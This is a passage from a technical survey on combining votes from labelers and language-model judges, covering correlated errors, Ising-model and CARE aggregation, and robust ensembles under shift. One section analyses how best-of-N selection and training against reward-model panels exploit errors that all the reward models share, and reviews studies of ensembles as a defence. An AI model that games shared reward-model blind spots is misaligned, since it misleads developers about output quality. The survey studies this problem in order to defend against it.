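| Accuracy of each labeler | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 97% | 98% | 78% |
| Unanimous votes that are right | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74% |

Two of these labelers disagree on 18% of ordinary items but never in the blind spot, so their disagreement rate falls to 14.4%, while the share of items that both get wrong rises from 1% to 20.8%. No method that uses only the votes can detect this problem, because the votes would look the same if the new items were so easy that all three labelers got them right. In that case, each labeler's accuracy really would be 92%.

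Adding a fourth labeler with the same blind spot doesn't expose the shared errors, because the six pairwise agreement rates still fit four equal accuracies perfectly. The panel is unanimous on 78% of target items and wrong on a quarter of those, so checking ten unanimous items against true labels would turn up at least one error 95% of the time.

### The effective number of labelers

Record each labeler's answer on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If these error records have the same variance for every labeler and an average pairwise correlation of $r$, the variance of their mean over $k$ labelers is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$ times that of one labeler. Independent labelers would reach the same variance with a panel of size

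$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

This is the *effective number of labelers*, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. It can't exceed $1/r$, however many labelers join the panel. In the blind-spot example, $r$ rises from 0 to 0.64, and the effective number falls from 3 to 1.3.

Kohli measured the correlation between judges' errors on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single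 judge on 71.8%.

Using judges from different vendors did little to reduce shared errors. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

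Some of the correlation may come from the answer key. If most annotators chose a debatable answer, every judge that prefers the other answer is marked wrong on the same pair. But this can't explain most of the correlation, which was still about 0.30 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On RewardBench, where the right choice is fixed, it was 0.44.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports a similar ceiling for 13 open-weight judges that rated answers on qualities such as helpfulness. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third, which the paper converts into ceilings of 2.0 and 1.4 judges. This conversion isn't valid, because the formula needs correlations between the judges' errors rather than their scores. Two perfect judges would give identical scores, and the formula would count them as one.

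They also recorded whether each judge's scores came close to the reference scores, which is a better measure. On this measure, the correlation between judges was 0.45 to 0.53, so the ceiling is still about two. In direct tests, the error of the combined score fell as panels grew from one judge to three and hardly changed with four, the largest panel they tried.

The effective number describes the variance of the average vote but doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three labelers each err on 20% of items, and any two of them are both wrong on 8%. The error correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 2. If all three are wrong whenever two are, the majority errs on 8% of items. If at most two are ever wrong on the same item, the majority errs on 24%, which is worse than a single labeler.

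### Weights for pairs of votes

If labelers share errors, the aggregator can model the dependence instead of ignoring it. Suppose two labelers each flag 80% of violations and 10% of innocent posts. They flag violations independently, but their false alarms mostly coincide. Both flag 8% of innocent posts, and each flags another 2% alone. A flag from only one labeler is $0.16/0.02=8$ times as probable for a violation as for an innocent post. Flags from both are also $0.64/0.08=8$ times as probable, so the second flag adds no evidence. A rule that assumes independence would use a ratio of 64. If 5% of posts are violations, that rule gives a post with two flags a 0.77 probability of being a violation, but the correct probability is 0.30.

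No weighted vote can express this, because a weighted vote always adds the same amount for the second flag. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give pairs of votes their own weights. With $a_i$ now equal to 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the probability of a set of votes in class $y$ is

$$P(a\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i^{(y)}a_i+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}^{(y)}a_ia_j\Big).$$

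The number $h_i^{(y)}$ sets how readily labeler $i$ flags items of that class, and $W_{ij}^{(y)}$ is positive if labelers $i$ and $j$ tend to flag the same ones. Physicists developed this form, the Ising model, to describe magnets. Writing 1 for violations and 0 for innocent posts, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a violation as

$$b+\sum_i\big(h_i^{(1)}-h_i^{(0)}\big)a_i+\sum_{i<j}\big(W_{ij}^{(1)}-W_{ij}^{(0)}\big)a_ia_j,$$

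where $b$ is a constant. In the example, each flag has a weight of 5.17 and the pair has a weight of −5.17, which cancels the second flag. If the dependence is the same in both classes, the pair weights are zero and the rule is a weighted vote again, but its weights differ from those that independence would give.

Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the danger of assuming independence with three judges, two of which usually agree. For one set of votes, the correct probability of class 1 is 0.038, but a rule that assumes independence gives 0.968, even with each judge's exact error rates. That set of votes occurs on only about 0.25% of items, and over all items the rule is right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best rule.

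They also prove that the gap can persist however many judges join. In one version of their construction, about 32% of a very large panel flags an innocent post. For 80% of violations, 93% of the panel flags the post, and for the other 20%, only 7% does. The independence rule always labels that 20% innocent. The best rule labels a post a violation when the vote is very lopsided in either direction, and its error goes to zero as the panel grows.

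These results assume that the parameters are known. Balasubramanian and colleagues fit them to unlabeled votes with a version of the EM algorithm, but they leave open when this converges to the right rule. The votes can't determine the parameters with fewer than five labelers, because the full model has $k(k+1)+1$ parameters and $k$ labelers produce only $2^k-1$ free pattern frequencies. If both classes have the same dependence between labelers, the minimum is four. Even with enough labelers, the two hidden classes that the algorithm finds may be easy and hard items instead of innocent posts and violations.

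Six language-model judges gave these accuracies:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same dependence in both classes | Ising, separate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The gains of 7 to 8 points over the weighted vote are large, but the researchers tuned the methods' settings by hand for the best performance. This may favor the models with more settings. The training and test items were random samples from the same datasets, so the experiment doesn't test how the methods perform under shift.

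In the large-panel construction, suppose the target includes new posts so harmless that only 7% of the judges flag them. The independence rule labels these posts correctly, but the Ising rule mislabels all of them because it has learned that such a low share means a violation.

### Separating quality from shared biases

Correlated errors can be useful if one knows their source. If one judge's score is quality plus a bonus for length, and another's is the length bonus alone, subtracting the second score from the first gives quality exactly. A panel's effective number describes a plain average of its scores, not a subtraction like this one. Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion out of a panel with an effective number of about two therefore seems too strong.

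Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for such patterns without true labels. They model the judges' scores as the result of quality and hidden *confounders*, which are other properties of an answer, such as its length, that affect several judges at once. The version for numerical scores works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it. Each off-diagonal entry of the inverse shows whether two judges' scores are still related after accounting for all the other judges.
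2. Split the inverse into a sparse part, for direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, for hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of the low-rank part. Each one represents a factor and shows how strongly it affects each judge.
4. Assume that the strongest factor is quality, and weight the judges by how strongly it affects them.

A second version, which handles classes, sorts the judges into three groups and averages products of votes from all three, much as the triplet formula uses products of two votes. It uses these averages to recover how the judges vote for each combination of quality and confounder.

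The first version provably recovers the factors if they are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in orthogonal patterns, meaning that the products of the two factors' effects on each judge sum to zero. The last condition fails if every judge gives higher scores to better answers and also to longer ones, because all the products are then positive. The proof allows small violations, but a bias that shifts every judge's scores in the same direction is a large one. The second version requires the three groups to be independent given quality and the confounder, and its proof assumes that the algorithm has found the right groups.

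Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small judges. On six datasets with numerical scores, the first version had the lowest error every time. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, but a plain average did better than majority voting there, and the improvement over that was 9%. On classification and preference tasks, the results varied more:

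| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Dawid-Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

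The better of the two versions beats every method in the table on every dataset, but the other can do worse than majority voting, as it does on SHP. An operator without labels might not know which to use.

One of the inferred confounders looked like text length. Its correlation with length was 0.49 on a set of peer reviews but only 0.12 on PKU-SAFER.

The experiment closest to a shift test added emojis or a fake citation to answers without changing their meaning. CARE's combined scores moved by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale for the emojis and 0.23 for the citation, compared with 0.51 and 0.33 for a plain average. The experiment measures stability rather than accuracy, so an aggregator that gave every answer the same score would do best.

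The assumption that quality is the strongest factor can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose four judges respond only to quality and three only to length, all equally strongly and with the same amount of noise. If quality and length vary equally in the source, the quality factor has an eigenvalue of 0.80 and the length factor 0.75. If the variance of length doubles in the target, the length factor's eigenvalue rises to 0.86, above the quality factor's. An operator who refits the model to the target will then select the three judges that respond to length.

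Keeping the source weights avoids the mistake in this case, as does matching each target factor to the source factor that affects the same judges. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor, which is safer if those ratings come from the target.

### Optimization against a panel

Developers often use labelers called *reward models* to score a language model's outputs, then select or train for high scores. This itself shifts the outputs toward whatever the reward models overrate.

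Suppose every reward model in a panel gives top scores to a certain kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of a language model's outputs. In a random sample, the problem would look minor. But if the developer generates 32 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score, a procedure called *best-of-32 sampling*, 27% of the chosen answers are of this kind. With 500 answers per prompt, 99% are. If each reward model instead overrated a different kind of answer, averaging would reduce the effect of each error, and good answers could still score highest.

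Two studies from 2023 tested panels of reward models as a defense against overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) found that scoring cautiously, such as by taking the panel's lowest score, greatly reduced the problem in a simulated setting. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data could score optimized outputs very differently. Panels helped, and they helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some exploits survived because every member made the same error.

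Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of this. They write each score as true quality plus an error, after removing any constant bias for the prompt. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the panel's average error is $v=\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. When the developer keeps the best-scoring of $N$ outputs, the expected loss compared with the truly best one is at most

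$$2\sqrt{2v\ln N}.$$

For example, if quality and errors both follow normal distributions with variance 1, the best of 32 outputs has an average quality of 2.07.

| Panel | True quality of the chosen output | Amount by which its score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 models, error correlation 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| 100 models, error correlation 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
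| 4 models, independent errors | 1.85 | 0.46 |

Four independent models do better than a hundred correlated ones. Selection still improves quality in every row, because normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. The bound similarly assumes that extreme errors are rare. It also covers a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centered and moderate throughout the search. Training a model against the panel can break that condition.

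Afrin and Shihab also prove a general form of the ambiguity in the blind-spot example. The scores stay the same if any function of the outputs that averages zero is added to true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, so the scores can't be used to determine how much error the judges share. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges, and averaging already reduces that part. If the correlation between four judges' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls by 80%, while the variance of the average error rises from 0.63 to 0.93.

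Measuring shared error therefore requires an outside standard, but errors in that standard look like errors shared by all the judges. Comparing judges with a single stronger model can thus make the judges seem more alike than they are. Using two standards with independent errors solves this, because the covariance between one judge's errors measured against the first standard and another judge's errors measured against the second equals the true covariance of the two judges' errors. Such standards are hard to find. Two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on math answers and −0.21 on open-ended ones.

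In their main test, five judges chose among 32 answers to school math problems from a very small language model. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. These are the shares of problems for which each method chose a correct one:

| Method | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, first version | 9.2% |
| Plain average | 10.0% |
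| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights from the error covariance | 10.8% |

The differences between methods could be due to chance. On average across panels of each size, five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. Every method missed most of the problems it could have got right on this task. These results come from a single task with a weak generator, so they don't rule out larger gains from better weights elsewhere.

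### Are ensembles especially robust?

Deep ensembles average the predictions of several neural networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. Researchers had often recommended them for shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared them with larger single networks and found that an ensemble's accuracy under shift was about what its source accuracy would predict for a single network. In this sense, ensembles have no special robustness. An operator who can get the same source accuracy from one larger model should expect about the same target accuracy, though an ensemble may still be the more practical way to reach it.

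Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Are Ensembles Really Effective?* that combining classifiers helps most when their disagreement rate is high relative to their error rate. In the blind-spot example, that ratio falls from 1.8 in the source to 0.5 in the target. Majority voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% in the source, but only from 28% to 22% in the target. If the shift instead made the labelers fail on different items, disagreement would rise along with the errors, and voting would keep more of its benefit.

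Which of these happens seems to depend on how the labelers were made. In the earlier tests of agreement-on-the-line, agreement usually fell along with accuracy for separately trained networks. It barely fell for some lightly retrained copies of one pretrained model, so the copies must have shared nearly all of their extra errors. A panel made from one language model with several prompts or light retraining therefore protects poorly against shift.

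Kohli's data give only indirect evidence about language-model judges, because they compare different kinds of items instead of following one panel through a shift. The error correlation hardly changed with the wording of the prompt, but it did change with the items. On the sentence pairs, the correlation was about 0.34 when the correct answer was "neutral", giving an effective number of 2.4, and 0.48 when it was "contradiction", giving 1.85. A target with more contradictions than the source would probably have a lower effective number, even if the judges had not changed.

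## Weights chosen for the worst case

Most of the methods so far try to estimate what has changed and correct the weights for it. When nobody can estimate the shift, an operator can instead choose weights that do tolerably well under every shift in some set.

Suppose each item belongs to class A or class B, and let *risk* mean average loss, such as the error rate. Model 1 has a risk of 0.1 on class A and 0.5 on class B. Model 2 has a risk of 0.3 on both. If 80% of source items belong to class A, model 1 has a source risk of $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.5=0.18$, compared with 0.30 for model 2. Model 2 has the lower risk when class B makes up more than half of the items. If the target contains only class B, model 1 has a risk of 0.5 and model 2 has a risk of 0.3.

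### A radius or an acceptable risk

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) chooses the weights $w$ whose worst risk over a set of targets is lowest. Write $\pi$ for the target's class proportions, $\pi_s$ for the source's and $R(w,\pi)$ for the risk. The problem is

$$\min_w\;\max_{\pi:\,D(\pi,\pi_s)\le\rho}R(w,\pi),\qquad D(\pi,\pi_s)=\sum_j\pi_j\ln\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{s,j}}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the proportions are the same and grows as they move apart. The *radius* $\rho$ is the largest divergence the weights must withstand. In the example, the two models are equally good when the classes are equally common, at a divergence of 0.223 from the source. If the operator has to pick one model, DRO picks model 1 for any radius below 0.223 and model 2 for any radius above it, but few operators could say whether they expect a divergence of 0.2 or 0.25.

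*Robust satisficing* replaces the radius with an acceptable level of risk, $\tau$. It then looks for the weights with the lowest *fragility*, which is the smallest slope $\kappa\ge0$ such that

$$R(w,\pi)\le\tau+\kappa\,D(\pi,\pi_s)\quad\text{for every }\pi.$$

Robust satisficing allows the risk to exceed the acceptable level when the class proportions shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. At an acceptable level of 0.32, model 2 has a fragility of zero because its risk is 0.30 whatever the proportions. Model 1 has a fragility of 0.123, so robust satisficing picks model 2. At an acceptable level of 0.25, it picks model 1, because model 2's risk exceeds that level even on the source.

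An acceptable risk is easier to discuss than a divergence, but the operator still has to choose a number, and here the decision changes when that number crosses 0.30. The criterion also doesn't distinguish between options with zero fragility. For example, using model 1 on a random 10% of items and model 2 on the rest would keep the risk at or below 0.32 for all class proportions and lower the source risk from 0.30 to 0.288, but robust satisficing ranks this no higher than using model 2 alone.

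### The Robust Satisficing Ensemble

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, apply this criterion to a weighted average of the models' probabilities. They measure loss with the Brier score, summed over classes. For items of class $j$, the risk is then a quadratic function of the weights:

$$r_j(w)=w^\top A_jw+b_j^\top w+1.$$

Each entry of the matrix $A_j$ is the average product of two models' probability vectors on items of class $j$. Each entry of $b_j$ is $-2$ times the average probability that a model gives to the correct class.

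The matrix $A_j$ records which errors the models share. Suppose two models each give the correct class a probability of 1 on 70% of items and 0 on the rest, so each has a Brier risk of 0.6. Their average also has a risk of 0.6 if they fail on the same items, but its risk is 0.3 if they never fail on the same item. The off-diagonal entry of $A_j$ is 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which accounts for the whole difference in risk.

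After computing $A_j$ and $b_j$ once from labeled source data, the algorithm alternates between finding the worst class proportions and adjusting the weights:

1. Compute each class's risk $r_j$ at the current weights.
2. Find the fragility $\kappa$ by solving $\tau=\kappa\ln\sum_j\pi_{s,j}e^{r_j/\kappa}$. The researchers approximate the solution with a power series.
3. Compute the worst-case class proportions, which are proportional to $\pi_{s,j}e^{r_j/\kappa}$. This *exponential tilt* makes classes with a high risk more common.
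4. Choose new weights that minimise the risk under these proportions, with a small penalty for moving far from the current weights. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

For model 1 in the opening example, with an acceptable level of 0.32, the tilt raises class B's share of items from 20% to 87%. If the penalty is large enough and fragility is computed exactly, the weights approach a point where no small change would reduce fragility, though this may not be the best point overall.

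### Tests on eight language models

The panel consisted of eight open language models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers progressively increased the hardest class's share of the test set on two datasets, SST-5 (rating the sentiment of movie reviews on a five-point scale) and TREC (sorting questions into six types). The other two datasets have natural shifts. For CivilComments (detecting toxic comments), the results cover several demographic groups. For HuffPost (categorising news headlines), the researchers fitted the weights on headlines from 2012–2015 and tested them on headlines from 2016–2018.

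The table gives accuracy in percent. "Source-fitted" weights minimise average loss on the source. GroupDRO is a worst-case method that gives more weight to the classes with the highest loss.

| Test set | Equal weights | Source-fitted | GroupDRO | Robust Satisficing Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, no shift | 52.1 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| SST-5, 45% moved to hardest class | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
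| SST-5, hardest class only | 25.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| TREC, no shift | 77.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| TREC, hardest class only | 61.7 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 72.0 |
| CivilComments, overall | – | 70.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments, worst group | – | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| HuffPost, overall | – | 78.1 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| HuffPost, worst year | – | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

On SST-5, weights chosen for the worst case lowered accuracy by 4.9 points without a shift and raised it by 8 points under the most extreme shift. They still lowered accuracy when 31% of the test set had moved to the hardest class. On TREC, they lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points without a shift and already raised it when 32% had moved.

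On SST-5, a single stable model did nearly as well as the ensemble. GPT-OSS-20B alone averaged 39.9% over all shift levels, compared with 40.3% for the ensemble. It scored 48.8% without a shift and 35.2% on the hardest class. On CivilComments, Phi-3.5-mini alone scored 58.6% on its worst group, compared with 59.7% for the ensemble. But an operator would need to know in advance which model was stable, and that varied by dataset. On TREC, the ensemble beat the best single model by 2.8 points on average.

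The comparison with other robust methods is less convincing. Cetinkaya and colleagues set the acceptable risk separately for each dataset, as high as their algorithm could handle, but left the other methods at fixed published settings. One of these, KL-RS, also minimises fragility, but with an acceptable loss only 10% above that of the source-fitted weights. It scored 28.8% on the hardest class of SST-5. The new method's higher tolerance may explain much of the difference, because the method beat GroupDRO there only when the acceptable risk was above about 0.75.

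The theory covers label shift, where class proportions change but the risk within each class stays the same. CivilComments and HuffPost don't fit, because comments about different groups and headlines from different years also differ within a class. The researchers acknowledge this and extend the guarantee to any fixed set of groups whose shares change while the data within each group stay the same. But their experiments on natural shifts used only the class labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover the gains there, though they are encouraging.

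The guarantee also fails if a labeler itself changes. If model 2's risk on class B rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its risk with equal classes becomes 0.375, but its calculated fragility at 0.32 stays zero.

### Forecasters who may share evidence

Worst-case reasoning can also deal with unknown dependence between labelers. Two calibrated forecasts of 0.8 for the same post imply 0.8 if both rest on the same evidence, as in the earlier example of a labeler that copies another. If the evidence is independent given the true label, the answer depends on the class proportions. Bayes' rule multiplies the forecasters' odds and divides by the prior odds, because both forecasts already include the prior:

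$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\cdot\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

| Share of violations $\pi$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after two independent forecasts of 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When violations are rare, a forecast of 0.8 implies strong evidence of a violation, and two such forecasts are nearly conclusive. But if 90% of posts are violations, two forecasts of 0.8 imply that both forecasters saw evidence against a violation, so the combined probability is below 0.8.

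Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, ask how well an aggregator can do if it has only the forecasts and no past data. They aim to minimise the aggregator's worst-case *regret*, which is the average squared difference between its probability and that of someone who sees all the evidence and knows how it arises.

Without any restriction on the evidence, no aggregation rule has a lower worst-case regret than always answering 0.5, which has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Suppose two forecasters each see a separate coin toss, and the event happens exactly when the tosses differ. Both forecasters always say 0.5, although the two tosses together determine whether the event happens.

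The problem becomes manageable if one forecaster knows everything the other does and possibly more, even if the aggregator can't tell which one that is. The plain average has a regret of 0.0625 in this case. The worst situation for it is when one forecaster knows the answer and the other knows nothing and says 0.5, which puts the average 0.25 away from the truth. Always following the more extreme forecast is worse still, with a regret of at least 0.071. The best rule lies between these two and weights each forecast by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance $u_i=x_i(1-x_i)$. The combined forecast is then

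$$\frac{u_2x_1+u_1x_2}{u_1+u_2}.$$

If the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart, the rule uses $\sqrt{u_i}$ instead of $u_i$. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, the rule gives 0.82, while the plain average gives 0.75. Its worst-case regret is $(5\sqrt5-11)/8\approx0.0225$, and no rule can guarantee less.

For two forecasters with independent evidence and an unknown prior, Arieli and colleagues apply Bayes' rule with the average forecast as a guess for the prior. This rule has a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can have a regret below 0.0225. Some algebra shows that the formula is the same as precision weighting when the forecasts are at most 0.4 apart, so an operator only has to choose between the two assumptions when the forecasts are further apart than that.

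Adding forecasters doesn't help if the prior is unknown. Suppose three quarters of a very large panel say 0.75 and the rest say 0.25. If the prior is 0.5 and the evidence is independent, the event is almost certainly true. If the prior is 0.7 instead, the event is almost certainly false, because a forecast of 0.75 is then only weak evidence for it, while a forecast of 0.25 is strong evidence against it. As the panel grows, the worst-case regret returns to 1/4. An operator who can estimate the target's class proportions should therefore use that estimate instead of a rule designed for an unknown prior.

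*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies how to combine two forecasts of an event that remains uncertain even with all the evidence. For example, the evidence might show only whether a patient belongs to a low-risk or a high-risk group, and the aggregator doesn't know either group's risk. The paper's rule adds the forecasts' log-odds and multiplies the sum by a constant $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1 treats the forecasts as separate evidence, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 averages their log-odds.

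With independent evidence, $\alpha=0.585$ gives a regret of 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. In the original setting, where all the evidence could settle the question, $\alpha=0.517$ gives 0.0226, almost the lower limit for that setting. Chen and colleagues found these regrets by numerical search. For two forecasts of 0.8, the rules give 0.84 and 0.81, much closer to 0.8, the answer for shared evidence, than to 0.94. The results are this low because the prior is unknown, since the setting already assumes independent evidence.

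Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each forecaster is calibrated. In their example, two forecasters predict rain over a period split into three equal parts:

| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Plain average | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

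Calibration alone determines the last column. Forecaster 2 predicts 2/3 only in the first part, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Forecaster 1 predicts 1/3 in both the first and middle parts, so the frequency of rain over the two must average 1/3, which means it never rains in the middle part.

Usually many frequencies fit the calibration conditions. The method solves a linear program to choose the decisions with the best guaranteed payoff over all of them. If the forecasters are exactly calibrated, this guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from the best single forecaster. It can be lower than what someone who knew the full model would get, but in the paper's example the difference is small, 1.64 compared with 1.67 per decision.

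The method needs only the frequency of each combination of forecasts, which an operator can measure on the target without labels. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten labelers with ten possible scores each have ten billion. The method also relies completely on calibration, which often doesn't carry over from source to target, so it is robust to unknown dependence but not to most shifts.

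### Labels that arrive in sequence

If each item's true label becomes known soon after the decision, an operator can keep adjusting the weights without modelling the shift. The standard method, Hedge, multiplies each labeler's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_i}$ after every item, where $\ell_i$ is the labeler's loss and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The aggregator uses the weighted average of the labelers' probabilities.

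Hedge adapts slowly after a change. Suppose labeler 1 errs on 10% of items and labeler 2 on 30%, and their error rates swap after 1,000 items. By then, labeler 2 has made about 200 more errors than labeler 1. Labeler 2 then needs about 1,000 more items to catch up, whatever the learning rate.

The *fixed-share* update, from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solves this by redistributing a small share $\gamma$ of the total weight after every item. With $n$ labelers, a common version is

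$$v_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i}}{\sum_jw_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}},\qquad w_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,v_i+\frac{\gamma}{n}.$$

No weight can fall below $\gamma/n$. In the example, with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\eta=1$, labeler 2's weight never falls below 0.005, and it overtakes labeler 1's weight within about 30 items of the swap on average.

The guarantee compares the aggregator with someone who knew in advance when to switch labelers. For log loss and $\eta=1$, the argument is short:

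1. Fixed share is equivalent to Bayes' rule over all possible *sequences* of labelers. Each sequence starts with a random labeler. At every step it keeps the same labeler with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise draws one at random.
2. Over $T$ items, a sequence with $k$ changes therefore has a prior probability of at least $\frac1n\left(\frac{\gamma}{n}\right)^k(1-\gamma)^{T-1-k}$.
3. A Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any sequence in it by at most minus the logarithm of that sequence's prior probability. This gives

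$$\text{extra loss}\;\le\;(k+1)\ln n+k\ln\frac1\gamma+(T-1-k)\ln\frac1{1-\gamma}.$$

The best share rate is about $k/T$, which makes the bound roughly $(k+1)\ln n+k\ln(T/k)+k$. With ten labelers, 10,000 items and 5 changes, the extra loss is at most 57 in total, or 0.006 per item. With 500 changes, it can be 0.31 per item, nearly half the 0.69 that an aggregator loses by always answering 0.5. Fixed share therefore suits occasional changes but gives little protection when the best labeler changes every few items.

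For losses between 0 and 1, Herbster and Warmuth also give an algorithm whose extra loss is of order $k\ln n+k\ln(L/k)$, where $L$ is the total loss of the best sequence with $k$ changes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of items.

Nobody knows $k$ in advance. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, tunes the share rate automatically at a small additional loss, but the method needs memory that grows with the length of the sequence. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) argues that no constant rate suits both stable and volatile periods, and adjusts the rate as the data arrive.

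*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) tested fixed share on forecasts of hard-drive failures. With any share rate of at least $1/T$, fixed share had a total log loss 394 to 420 lower than the best single forecaster's when the weights were updated quarterly, and 518 to 527 lower when they were updated yearly. Always switching to the forecaster with the best record so far did worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 with quarterly updates and 408 with yearly ones. Some of fixed share's gain may come from averaging the forecasts rather than tracking the best forecaster, since the yearly version had only nine rounds for 31 forecasters.

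The guarantee compares fixed share with the best single labeler in each period, and that labeler may be worse than a good combination. An operator can address this by treating whole aggregators, such as a majority vote, a source-fitted model and a worst-case ensemble, as the labelers. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing how much past data to use, with one candidate for each window length. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) suggests keeping the existing model in the pool and adding new ones with little or no initial weight.

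All of this requires true labels. If they arrive 500 items late, the aggregator uses outdated weights for at least 500 items after each change.

### The argument for equal weights

Equal weights can't become outdated, because they aren't fitted to data. They also minimize worst-case risk if the operator has no reason to expect one labeler to degrade less than another. Suppose that for every shift the operator considers possible, the same shift with the labelers' roles swapped is also possible. Any set of weights then has the same worst-case risk as its reordered versions. Averaging all the reordered versions gives equal weights, and for a convex loss such as the Brier score, the average can't have a higher worst-case risk than they do.

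The same reasoning often favors a majority vote. In the earlier panel of independent labelers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the log-odds weights always follow the first labeler:

| | Log-odds weights from the source | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| First labeler falls to 50% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

The majority vote does 3.2 points worse if nothing changes and 20 points better if the first labeler fails, so it is the better choice if the chance of such a failure is above about 14%.

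Results on real data often support simple averaging. In the animal-picture test, majority voting was competitive with importance-weighted aggregation and beat weights fitted to all past data. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), an equal average of three forecasts reduced the error in 24 of 28 combinations of dataset and base model, with a mean change of −1.5%. But in the worst case it raised the error by 9.1%, because a harmful forecast got a third of the weight.

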